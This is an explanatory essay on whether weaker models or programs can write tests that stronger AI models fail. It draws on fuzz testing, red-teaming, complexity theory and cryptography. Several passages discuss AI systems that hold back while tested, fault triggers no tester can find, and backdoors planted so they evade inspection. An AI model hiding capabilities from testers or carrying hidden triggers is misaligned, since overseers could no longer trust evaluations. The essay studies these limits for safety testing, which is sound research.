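# Can a weaker model write hard tests for a stronger one?

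## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Developers look for faults in AI systems by testing them. A person or a program writes inputs that might make the system go wrong, and a person or a program judges whether the responses are acceptable. When the search is deliberately hostile, people call it red-teaming. AI models now write many of these tests, partly because they are cheap and partly because human experts find it harder each year to write questions that the newest models get wrong. The model that writes a test may be less capable than the model that takes it, and it is not obvious that such a test can still find faults.

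In an old case from software engineering, a very weak tester found faults in standard programs. In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line put stray characters into his commands, and programs at the other end crashed. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, then wrote fuzz, a small program that produces only random characters. They fed its output to 88 standard utilities, including text editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of UNIX. Roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities on each version crashed or hung. IBM had already put its version through commercial product testing, but 12 of the 49 utilities the group tested on it still failed.

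Some thirty years later, an updated version of the same test still found failures in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 12 of 76 on MacOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*).

Expert programmers wrote those utilities, and the random-character program contains no information about any of them. But the comparison with language models is limited, because nobody can score a text editor and a stream of random characters on one scale of ability, and a text editor does not reason about its input. Language models do, in some sense, and they can sometimes anticipate a trap. Answering the question for language models therefore requires separate evidence on whether a tester can write tests that a more capable system fails, under what conditions, and how large the gap in capability can be before the tests stop finding failures.

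### Generator, target and checker

Every test of this kind involves a generator, a target and a checker. The generator produces the test case and may be a model, a program or a person. The target is the system under test. The checker decides whether the test is valid and whether the target failed it. Researchers also call the generator an attacker, proposer or challenger; the target a victim or solver; and the checker a judge, verifier or oracle. One system sometimes fills two of these roles.

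A valid test is a well-posed case with a correct answer or a clear standard of acceptable behaviour. A hard test is a valid test that the target model fails, always or at some stated rate. Hard tests must be valid because anyone can make a model fail by leaving a necessary fact out of the question, and such a failure teaches us nothing about the model.

To produce a hard test, somebody has to propose a case, make sure it is valid, make the target fail, and recognise the failure. In the fuzz experiment, the generator needed little skill because it only had to propose cases. Every case was valid, since a utility should handle any input without crashing. The failures came from mistakes the utilities' programmers had already made, and a script recognised them by looking for the "core" file that UNIX leaves when a program crashes.

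The drawback was a crude checker. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from the Wisconsin group, gives the example of a compiler that should turn Java source into machine-readable code but instead prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin. The compiler passes as long as it neither crashes nor hangs.

Other tests divide the work of writing and checking differently. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), language models write programming puzzles for each other. Each puzzle is a short piece of code that returns "true" for the right input, and the model that writes it must also supply a working solution. A model could not write one by producing random characters, because almost no random string is a program, let alone a puzzle with a known answer. Checking needs no judgement, because a computer runs the code on the writer's solution and on the opponent's. Attempts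 to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous advice are nearly the reverse. A request is easy to propose, but somebody has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful or only sounds harmful.

The tests a generator can write also depend on how much of the target it can see. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* distinguishes black-box testing, where the tester sees only how the program responds, from gray-box testing, where the tester also sees which parts of the code ran, and white-box testing, where the tester can inspect the program's internals. Access to AI models varies in a similar way. A tester may see only the model's replies, or also the probabilities behind them, or the model's numerical weights. A weaker generator may be able to compensate by seeing more of the target.

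### What "weaker" can mean

The capability gap is the generator's ability minus the target's on a stated measure, so it is negative when the generator is weaker. The choice of measure affects the gap's size and sometimes its sign.

The plainest measure is the solve rate, the share of attempts in which a target answers a test correctly. An Elo rating, which comes from chess, summarises instead who beats whom. The difference between two ratings gives a player's expected score against the other, where a draw counts as half a win:

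P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A) / 400))

Here E_A and E_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. Ratings can be compared only within the pool of players that produced them. Researchers also use Elo points to express how far a supervisor lags behind the system it supervises. In the numerical examples of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time once the system is 400 points stronger than the baseline overseer. That figure does not apply to writing tests, which is a different task from supervising.

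Percentages compress differences near 0 and 100, and the logit scale spreads them out. Rises from 50% to 67% and from 98% to 99% both roughly double the odds of success, though the second looks much smaller. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%, and doubling the odds always adds about 0.7. Elo points are logits in another unit, with 400 points equal to about 2.3 logits. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) use the logit scale to relate attack success to the capability gap in what they call a "weak-to-strong" problem, where targets surpass their red-teamers.

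A "weaker" model can mean one that scores lower on a general benchmark, or one that uses less computation per attempt, since the same model plays worse with less time to reason. Henniger and Poesia entered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in their contest twice, once at its highest reasoning setting and once at a low one. Its rating fell from 1,445 to 739, a gap that would give the high-effort version an expected score of about 98% against the low-effort one. Its performance fell much more in generating puzzles than in solving them. At low effort, the model still solved 89.3% of the valid puzzles that opponents set it, compared with 97.6% at high effort. But it produced a valid puzzle that beat the opponent in only 9.5% of its turns as generator, down from 38.2%.

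"Weaker" may also mean less trained, either overall or for the task at hand. A small model trained at length against one target might do better against it than a much larger model without that training. "Weaker" may also refer to a narrower skill. Among the models in the same contest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, but only the seventh highest on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. Which model is weaker therefore depends on what the test covers.

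For one pair of models from the contest, these senses disagree about which model is weaker. The generator is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the target is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On public leaderboards, GLM-5.2 is slightly ahead on Humanity's Last Exam (41.4% against 40.3%) and SWE-Bench Pro (51.8% against 49.7%), so the capability gap is positive on both. In Elo points from the duels, the gap is −926. GPT-5.4 beat its opponents with a valid puzzle in 60.4% of its turns as generator, while GLM-5.2 did so in 8.1%. The leaderboard differences are small enough to be noise. The Elo ratings have wide error bars, but not wide enough to explain a gap of over 900 points.

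If duel ratings determine which model is weaker, the claim that weaker models write poor tests is partly circular, because half the turns in a duel consist of writing problems. A benchmark that measures only answering avoids this circularity, but the ability to answer may have little to do with writing tests.

### A red team stronger than its target

Paul Christiano's 2016 post "Red teams" is an early statement of the problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Ordinary training rewards a system for doing well on average, and a rare disaster barely affects the average. Christiano proposed having a red team construct situations in which the system would fail badly, so that developers could train it on those situations before it encountered them in use.

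According to the post, two things make the red team's job easier than it looks. First, its success can be verified. If somebody can confirm that a proposed situation makes the system fail, the team can try thousands of strategies and keep the few that work. Second, a constructed situation only has to be indistinguishable from reality to the target, so it doesn't need to be a perfect copy.

Christiano then assumed that, for the purpose of keeping AI under control, the red team would be more powerful than the system in training.

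The two advantages depend on that assumption to very different degrees. Verification depends on the checker, and a good checker can serve a weak generator as well as a strong one. There are exceptions, such as Christiano's own example of a failure triggered by a hash collision, which a weaker tester may have no feasible way to compute. Passing off a constructed situation as real depends on the assumption much more. A team more capable than its target can presumably anticipate what the target will notice. As the target's ability approaches the team's, the target may notice flaws that the team misses, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, becomes a practical obstacle.

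The assumption is also hard to satisfy at the frontier, because a developer's newest model is usually its most capable one and the developer has no stronger model to test it with. The developer can use an older model, people, or the new model itself. A copy of the new model is equally capable, but using it means relying on an untested system to search hard for its own faults. A large team of copies with plenty of time could count as more powerful than a single copy working quickly, which would satisfy the assumption if power means computation per attempt. It is less clear that this would satisfy the assumption for the failures that matter, since copies have the same blind spots.

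Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, also depend on this point. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes a step claiming that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding ways to cause unacceptable outcomes. The paper acknowledges that red teams will miss things, and that an AI system might devise a harmful strategy the team never considered. It suggests a margin of safety to partly compensate. If the system cannot do even a markedly easier version of the dangerous task, the developer can tolerate some shortfall in the red team's skill. This margin works for tests of what a system can do, but it gives much less assurance about a system that can do the task and holds back while testers are watching.

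### Repeated tries

Christiano's point about thousands of strategies follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, against a frozen target, meaning one that does not change during the search. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. A generator that succeeds on average once per 100 attempts is poor by most standards, but its chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%.

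A weaker generator then needs more attempts. One that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has only about a 5% chance of finding anything in 500 attempts, but a 99% chance in about 46,000. If each attempt takes very little compute, as it did for the fuzz program, needing a hundred times as many may be acceptable.

The calculation depends on a reliable checker, and the weaker the generator is, the more reliable the checker has to be. Suppose the generator succeeds once in 100 attempts, and the checker raises a false alarm on one in 100 of the rest. Five hundred attempts then yield about five real failures and about five false ones, with no way to tell them apart. If the generator succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts, the same checker would report about a hundred false failures for each real one.

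It also needs a success chance above zero on the target in question, which an average above zero doesn't guarantee. A success rate of 1% across 100 targets could mean that each target fails once in 100 attempts, or that one target fails every time and the other 99 never do, in which case further attempts on those 99 are wasted. It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent, since a language model given the same instructions 500 times may produce the same dozen ideas repeatedly.

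We can conclude much less from a search that finds no failures than from one that finds some. If 500 independent attempts find none, a standard rule of thumb puts the rate of finding a failure below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to this generator used with this checker. Many failures could still exist, and a different generator might find them easily.

FFmpeg, a video-processing library inside most browsers and phones, provides an example. In April 2026, its developers thanked Anthropic for patches to a 16-year-old vulnerability that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic said automated testing tools had already run the faulty line five million times without catching the fault (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The tools may never have run the line with an input that makes it fail, or they may have done so and their checker missed the failure.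 The number of clean runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

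## Proofs that hard problems can be easy to make

Some of the clearest cases of a weak generator defeating a strong target come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Complexity theorists compare how hard a problem is to make with how hard it is to solve, and their proofs can cover every possible solver.

### Problems built backwards from their answers

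Multiplying the primes 1,009 and 2,003 by hand takes sixteen single-digit multiplications and some adding, and gives 2,021,027. Somebody who sees only the product can find the primes by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will succeed at the 169th prime. With two eight-digit primes, the multiplication takes 64 single-digit steps, while the search takes between about 660,000 and 5.8 million divisions. Doubling the length of the primes quadruples the number of steps for the maker and roughly squares the number of divisions for the solver.

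The product of the two numbers is a planted instance, a problem built from a solution its maker already has. The maker doesn't need to be good at factoring or have access to the target model. The test is valid by construction, and checking an answer only requires multiplying two numbers.

RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on this asymmetry. A common size for its products is 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. To make one, a computer picks random odd numbers of about 308 digits and runs a fast test on each to see if it is prime. About one in 355 is, so an ordinary laptop soon has the two it needs. Finding them again by trial division would take more than 10^300 divisions. The best published method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, is far quicker than that. Its running time on a number N grows roughly as

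exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Theorists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps on inputs of length n stays below some fixed power of n. Schoolbook multiplication is efficient in this sense because it takes about n² steps. The number field sieve is not, because its number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits.

A one-way function is the general form of this asymmetry. Gutfreund and Ta-Shma (2006), in *New connections between derandomization, worst-case complexity and average-case complexity*, give the standard definition. A function f is one-way if some algorithm computes it in a fixed polynomial time and if, for every polynomial-time algorithm A and every constant c > 0, once n is large enough,

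Pr[A, given f(x), finds an input that f maps to f(x)] < 1/n^c

where x is a random input of length n. The order of the conditions matters for the question of weak testers. The maker's running time comes first, say n², and the maker must then defeat solvers that take n^10 or n^100 steps. If one-way functions exist, a generator can therefore be weaker than its targets by any polynomial factor in computing time and still produce tests that nearly always defeat them. A similar asymmetry can work against a tester, as in Christiano's example of a failure triggered by a hash collision.

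Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate because researchers have tried for decades without finding an efficient way to undo it.

### How long a planted instance stays hard

In 1991, RSA Laboratories began publishing a list of such products as public challenges. The largest that anyone had factored by 2020 was RSA-250, which has 829 bits. Factoring it took roughly 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog.

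That record was broken twice in September 2026. On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number that had been on the list since 1991. As Scientific American pointed out, anyone could confirm the result by dividing the published number by the 130-digit factor Lu supplied. On September 19, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit challenge number from 2001 and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

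Both tests took almost no work to make, stayed hard for 25 years or more, and were then solved without any new mathematics. The 896-bit number is only about seven times harder than the 829-bit one by the formula above, and better hardware and software can make up that difference. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, estimates that a 2,048-bit number is about 3.5 × 10^10 times as hard as the 896-bit one, which would mean about a trillion GPU-years at the rate of Weis's run. Going from 896 to 2,048 bits makes the maker's final multiplication only about five times longer.

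A maker can therefore leave a huge safety margin against faster computers, but that margin doesn't protect against a fundamentally better algorithm. In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind working with cryptographers found two ways to make 1,024-bit RSA easier to attack, though 2,048-bit keys remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Later that month, rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of one. In early December, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that a new and valid discovery exists but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber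 agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Even if factoring stays hard, it makes a poor test of an AI system. If a new model fails to factor a 2,048-bit product, its developer learns only that it shares a limit with everyone else. Developers want to find errors that are specific to the target, on tasks it is supposed to handle. A theorem from 2005 deals with that problem.

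### An error for every efficient algorithm

The theorem concerns satisfiability, or SAT. A Boolean formula uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine variables that can each be true or false. It is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the variables makes it true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or y)" is satisfiable, because it is true whenever y is true. If we add "and not y", no assignment works. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 assignments, which is far too many to try them all.

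SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. For SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. SAT is also NP-complete, which means a computer can efficiently translate any question in NP into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes.

BPP is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve using random coin flips, giving the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. If NP is not contained in BPP, no such algorithm exists for SAT, so every efficient algorithm meant to decide SAT must fail on some formulas. But the failures might be so rare that nobody would ever come across one.

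In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case...* (2007, first presented at a conference in 2005), Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma assume that NP is not contained in BPP. They prove that, under this assumption, for every efficient algorithm that tries to decide SAT there is an efficient procedure for producing random formulas on which that algorithm often errs.

The premise is unproved, though most theorists believe it. It implies P ≠ NP, the conjecture that no efficient algorithm without coin flips solves SAT. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest cases of SAT take time exponential in the number of variables. In November 2026, both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after the proof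 (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The refutation does not contradict the theorem's premise, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial.

### Using the target's answers against it

The proof is easiest to follow for a deterministic target that answers each formula with either a satisfying assignment or "don't know". Its only possible error is answering "don't know" on a satisfiable formula. Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma’s paper*, gives the argument for this case as follows.

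1. Choose a length n at which the target makes at least one error. There are infinitely many such lengths, because a programmer could repair a finite number of errors with a list of the right answers.
2. Consider the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n on which the target outputs 'don't know'". To prove it, somebody could present such a formula with a satisfying assignment. A computer could check the proof quickly, by testing the assignment and running the target on the formula.
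3. The statement is therefore a question in NP, and the generator can translate it into a formula, φ. Any satisfying assignment of φ encodes a formula on which the target errs.
4. Run the target on φ. If it outputs "don't know", it has made an error, because φ is satisfiable. If it outputs a satisfying assignment, the generator decodes the assignment and obtains a formula of length n on which the target errs.

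The generator gets an error in both cases, and at no point does it have to solve a hard formula itself.

Many SAT algorithms only output yes or no for whether a formula is satisfiable, so the argument needs one more step for them. The generator can use such a target to look for a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. It first runs the target on the original formula. If the output is yes, the generator runs the target with the first variable set to false and then with it set to true, keeps whichever version gets a yes, and repeats this with the next variable.

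Suppose the target answers yes for a formula with 300 variables, but no when the first variable is set to false and no when it is set to true. At least one of the three answers must be wrong, since any satisfying assignment makes the first variable either true or false. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, but it gives the generator three formulas on which the target errs at least once. The search can also produce a single formula on which the target errs. This happens if the target answers no to a satisfiable formula at the start, or if it keeps answering yes until every variable has a value and those values make the formula false.

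For a yes-or-no target, the generator runs this search on φ. If the search fails, the generator outputs the formulas on which it failed. If the search succeeds, the assignment it finds encodes a satisfiable formula on which the search must fail, so the generator runs the search again on that formula. Gutfreund and colleagues' central lemma is that, at infinitely many lengths, this procedure yields at most three formulas, at least one of which the target answers incorrectly.

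### How often the target errs

A target that flips coins may give different answers to the same formula, so the generator runs it many times on each of the three formulas and takes the majority answer for each. At least one majority answer is almost certainly wrong, and on that formula a single run of the target errs at least about half the time. If the generator outputs one of the three formulas at random, the target errs with probability at least 1/3 × 1/2 − ε = 1/6 − ε, where the tester can make ε as small as desired.

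Gutfreund and colleagues stated a bound of 3%, without trying to optimise it. Vereshchagin showed that their method gives 1/6 − ε if the formulas may vary in length, and then doubled the bound to 1/3 − ε by making better use of the majority counts. If the majority answer on one of the formulas comes up less than two-thirds of the time, the generator outputs that formula. The target gives each answer to it more than about a third of the time, so it is wrong that often whichever answer is right.

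Otherwise, let u, v and w be the shares of runs that give the majority answer on the three formulas. The generator chooses among the formulas with probabilities proportional to

1/(2u − 1), 1/(2v − 1) and 1/(2w − 1)

This favours formulas that the target answers less consistently. If the majority answers to three formulas have shares of 70%, 90% and 90%, the formulas' probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the target errs 40% of the time whichever one of the majority answers is wrong. With equal probabilities, the error rate would be only 30% if the 70% answer were the wrong one.

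A target that always gives the same answer to the same formula has shares of 100%. The generator then picks each formula with probability 1/3, so if only one answer is wrong, the target errs exactly 1/3 of the time. A coin flip would be wrong half the time. Vereshchagin left open whether the bound can be raised from 1/3 to 1/2.

The guarantee is much stronger for targets that have to produce a satisfying assignment. The procedure then ends with one formula instead of three, and the tester can make the target's probability of failure as close to 1 as they like. The form of the question matters because a target can get a yes-or-no answer right by luck, but not a satisfying assignment.

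### What the generator takes from the target

The generator in this theorem depends on the target much more than a generator that multiplies primes does. To write φ, it must describe the target's whole computation as a formula, so it needs full white-box access to the target's code.

The generator also needs a lot of time. Suppose the target takes n² steps on a formula of length n, and φ is about as long as the computation it describes. For n = 1,000, the target takes a million steps and φ has about a million symbols. The generator must then run the target on φ, which takes about 10^12 steps. A generator that runs the target can never be faster than the target. If "weaker" means having less computing time, this generator is stronger than the target, so the theorem does not show that a weak tester can defeat a strong target.

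In another sense the generator is very weak. Apart from calling the target, it only translates statements into formulas, substitutes values for variables and compares answers. It has no method of its own for solving SAT, and relies on the target for all the difficult steps in finding the target's errors.

Gutfreund and Ta-Shma describe a game between two players. One proposes an algorithm for SAT, and the other proposes a way of generating formulas. The second player wins if the algorithm errs often on those formulas. The theorem gives this player a winning strategy when the algorithm is chosen first, which corresponds to a frozen target. Cryptographers need a method of generating formulas that defeats every algorithm devised after it is published.

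Gutfreund and colleagues stress that their result does not give one efficient generator whose formulas are hard for every efficient algorithm. If a developer retrains a target on the errors a tester has found, the target becomes a new algorithm. It will have errors too, but the generator has to start again from the new code.

They offer a partial workaround, a single procedure that produces formulas on which every efficient algorithm errs with some noticeable probability. In essence, it picks a short program at random and attacks that program. Any particular target has a program of some fixed length, so the procedure picks it every so often. The procedure takes slightly more than polynomial time, which at a rate of n^(log n) would mean about 10^30 steps for n = 1,000. The guaranteed error rate may also shrink slowly towards zero as n grows.

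### Hard problems with and without known answers

The procedure described so far lacks a checker. When the target outputs "don't know" on φ, the generator has no satisfying assignment for φ either. It can conclude that φ is satisfiable only if the target makes an error at length n, and it has no general way to tell which lengths those are. At a length without errors, φ is unsatisfiable, so "don't know" is the right response and the generator wrongly reports a failure.

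Andrej Bogdanov, Kunal Talwar and Andrew Wan later closed this gap for solvers that search for satisfying assignments. As Vereshchagin states the result, it again assumes that NP is not contained in BPP. Then for every efficient randomised solver there is an efficient generator that, at infinitely many lengths, almost always produces a satisfiable formula together with a satisfying assignment, while the solver fails to find one with probability at least 2/3. Anyone can confirm the failure by checking the generator's assignment. These are planted instances in the full sense, but each generator still works against one known solver.

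Planted instances that defeat all efficient solvers at once require a stronger assumption, that one-way functions exist. If an efficient generator could produce such instances, the function from its random choices to formulas would be one-way (at infinitely many lengths), because recovering the choices from a formula would reveal the satisfying assignment. Conversely, any one-way function f yields such a generator. It picks a random x and computes f(x), and the solver must find an input that gives this output.

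In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which of these things exist. Nobody knows which world is ours. The definitions below follow *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness* (Hubáček, Naor and Yogev, 2016). The last two columns show what an efficient generator could make in each world.

| World | What holds there | Hard problems for one known target | Hard problems for all efficient solvers |
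|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Problems in NP are easy | No | No |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | Yes, with answers | No |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Yes, with answers | Yes, but without answers |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | Yes, with answers | Yes, with answers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography also exists | Yes, with answers | Yes, with answers |

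Pessiland is named for being the worst case for everybody. Hard problems turn up in ordinary use, but nobody can make hard problems with known answers for general use, so cryptography fails as well. An examiner in Pessiland could set questions that no candidate can answer, but would have no answer key and could not show that a better candidate would have done well. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan's result implies that even there, an examiner with one candidate's complete code and enough time could write questions with an answer key that this candidate fails.

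Heuristica shows how little the original theorem assumes. In that world, every fixed way of producing problems has some algorithm that handles it well, but no single algorithm handles them all. Gutfreund and colleagues considered a sixth world, "Super-Heuristica", in which one algorithm would do well on every efficiently generated set of problems. Their theorem shows that such a world cannot exist.

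### From algorithms to trained models

In practice, the theorem cannot be applied directly to a trained language model because of the model's size, even though the model is a frozen target with code known at least to its developer. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, the unit of text it processes, so a run over 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. Describing that run as a formula takes at least a few hundred symbols per multiplication, or more than 10^16 symbols in total. The generator would have to give the model this formula as a question, but a context window of a million tokens holds less than a billionth of it.

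This reflects a general limitation. The theorem applies to algorithms that accept inputs of any length, and it guarantees errors at infinitely many lengths but doesn't specify which. A model with a fixed context window accepts only finitely many inputs, so in principle it could be right on all of them without contradicting any conjecture about NP. Nobody expects a real model to be, but that is because of experience with models, not complexity theory.

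The proof also requires a mechanical checker. The generator can write "the target errs on this input" as a formula only because a computer can verify an error given the right evidence. Programming puzzles with a known solution and many mathematical problems meet this condition. A short, efficient check generally cannot determine whether a reply gives harmful advice, so the generator cannot write the formula φ for that case.

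Evaluation awareness makes no difference in this setting. A formula is satisfiable or not regardless of why somebody asks, so there is no separate "real use" in which the target might behave worse. If the target detects suspicious formulas and treats them with special care, that behaviour is part of the code that φ describes. A tester who sees only a model's replies and wants to know how it behaves when unobserved has neither advantage.

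The proof's method of finding contradictions between a model's answers also works without the enormous formula. Suppose a model says that a 40-person work schedule can meet a set of rules, then that no such schedule has Alice working on Monday, and then that none has Alice off on Monday. At least one of these answers is wrong, and a checker can tell this without being able to solve the scheduling problem. With an ordinary model, the tester has to search for such a contradiction and may not find one. A model can also be consistently wrong, in which case this check finds nothing.

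Planted instances carry over more directly, since a small program with no access to a model can write a factoring problem that the model has no known way to solve. This refutes any general claim that a generator must be as capable as its target. But it works because whoever writes the program can pick a subject where making problems is known to be far easier than solving them. A developer who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous advice or writes faulty code cannot choose the subject so freely, and for most such tasks nobody has shown a similar gap between making problems and solving them.

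## Failures that a weaker tester cannot produce

A planted instance is hard because its maker starts from the answer and everyone else has to search for it. The same asymmetry works against a tester when the target only has to recognise the answer. Christiano's "Red teams" gives the example of an AI system that behaves well unless its input contains two different messages with the same SHA-1 digest, in which case it does something disastrous. A tester could know exactly what the fault is and still be unable to write an input that triggers it.

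### The cost of a collision

SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a message of any length into a 160-bit digest. There are more possible messages than digests, so some messages must share a digest. Checking whether two messages share a digest takes two hash computations and a comparison. Finding two that do by brute force takes about 2^80 hash computations, or roughly 10^24.

When Christiano wrote the post in 2016, nobody had published a SHA-1 collision. Google (2017) announced the first one the following February. The search used a much better method than brute force but still took about 9.2 × 10^18 SHA-1 computations, or 6,500 years of CPU time and 110 years of GPU time. Finding the pair took more than 10^18 times as much computation as checking it.

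A system released in 2016 with this fault would have passed every test that anyone was then likely to pay for, but it could have failed a year later when a user gave it the published pair. Today the fault is easy to test for. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, reduced the cost of computing a new collision to about $11,000 on rented graphics processors. A tester can also make another colliding pair for free by adding the same text to the end of both published files.

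But the fault could also depend on a stronger hash function. For SHA-256, a brute-force search takes about 2^128 computations, or 3.7 × 10^19 times as many as Google's. A generator a million times more powerful than the target would fail to find that trigger, just as a weak one would, so Christiano's assumption of a red team stronger than its target doesn't solve the problem. The danger comes from anyone who has something the tester lacks, such as a secret, a better algorithm or a few more years.

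Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the problem at OpenAI in 2019, gave further examples. A system might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or evidence that the year is 2030. A tester can easily type "2030" but would find it harder to invent a convincing body of news from that year. A tester in 2019 could not even know whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed.

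These failures are consistent with Gutfreund and colleagues' theorem, in which a generator with the target's code finds errors in any efficient SAT algorithm. That generator uses the target's own attempts to solve formulas. A system with a hash trigger does not search for collisions, so the generator has no such attempts to use. The theorem also guarantees only that the generator will find some error, which may not be the one the tester worries about.

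### Planted triggers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can build this type of fault into a model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by altering a few minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The hidden mechanism is called a backdoor, and an input that sets it off is a trigger.

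The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. Even if an efficient tester can run both the original model and the backdoored one on any inputs, it has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. The inputs that activate the backdoor, called triggers, resemble digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Seeing some triggers doesn't help the tester make a new one.

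Every test the bank can write therefore gives the same result on the honest model and the dishonest one. Repeated tries don't help, because the chance of success per try is so small that no feasible number of tries is likely to succeed. A tester with white-box access to the backdoored model still can't construct a trigger, but may notice a signature check in its code.

The second theorem shows that a dishonest trainer can avoid leaving that clue in a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights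 and training data.

The second theorem, however, guarantees only that a tester can't detect the backdoor, not that the tester can't find faults. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger failures than the key provides. A tester can therefore still show that such a network goes wrong, even without being able to show that anyone tampered with it.

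### Whether ordinary training can produce such failures

Slightly altered inputs also mislead classifiers that nobody has tampered with. Researchers call these adversarial examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues list four ways in which planted triggers differ from them:

- Anyone can look for an ordinary adversarial example, but making a trigger requires the key.
- A dishonest trainer can plant triggers even when the honest training method would leave no adversarial examples at all.
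- Triggers can be present even if the client has verified every step of the training, unless the client has also verified the random numbers.
- Triggers need smaller changes. For an input of d numbers, an ordinary adversarial example typically needs a change of size about √d, and a trigger needs only about d^ε for some small ε. With a million numbers and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 against 4, leaving out constants.

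A developer testing its own model may not suspect sabotage. It will mainly want to know whether a model trained without sabotage can still have failures that no tester can produce.

Bogdanov and colleagues studied a class of networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances very much. Even when trained honestly, these networks have pairs of distinct inputs that produce almost identical outputs. Anyone can check such a pair by running the network on both inputs, but under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no efficient algorithm can find one.

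If the trainer was honest, nobody holds a key, so nobody can give the network such a pair, and one is very unlikely to turn up by accident. The result also doesn't cover ordinary language models, because training adjusts their first layer. It still shows that unreachable failures can exist without anybody designing them.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit in the other direction. The most familiar way to plant a trigger is poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with the bad response and other inputs with normal ones. If training on 10,000 labelled examples produces a model that reliably tells triggers from other inputs, anyone else with 10,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that tells them apart equally well. Training is itself an efficient learner, so poisoning can't install a rule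 that no efficient learner can pick up from examples.

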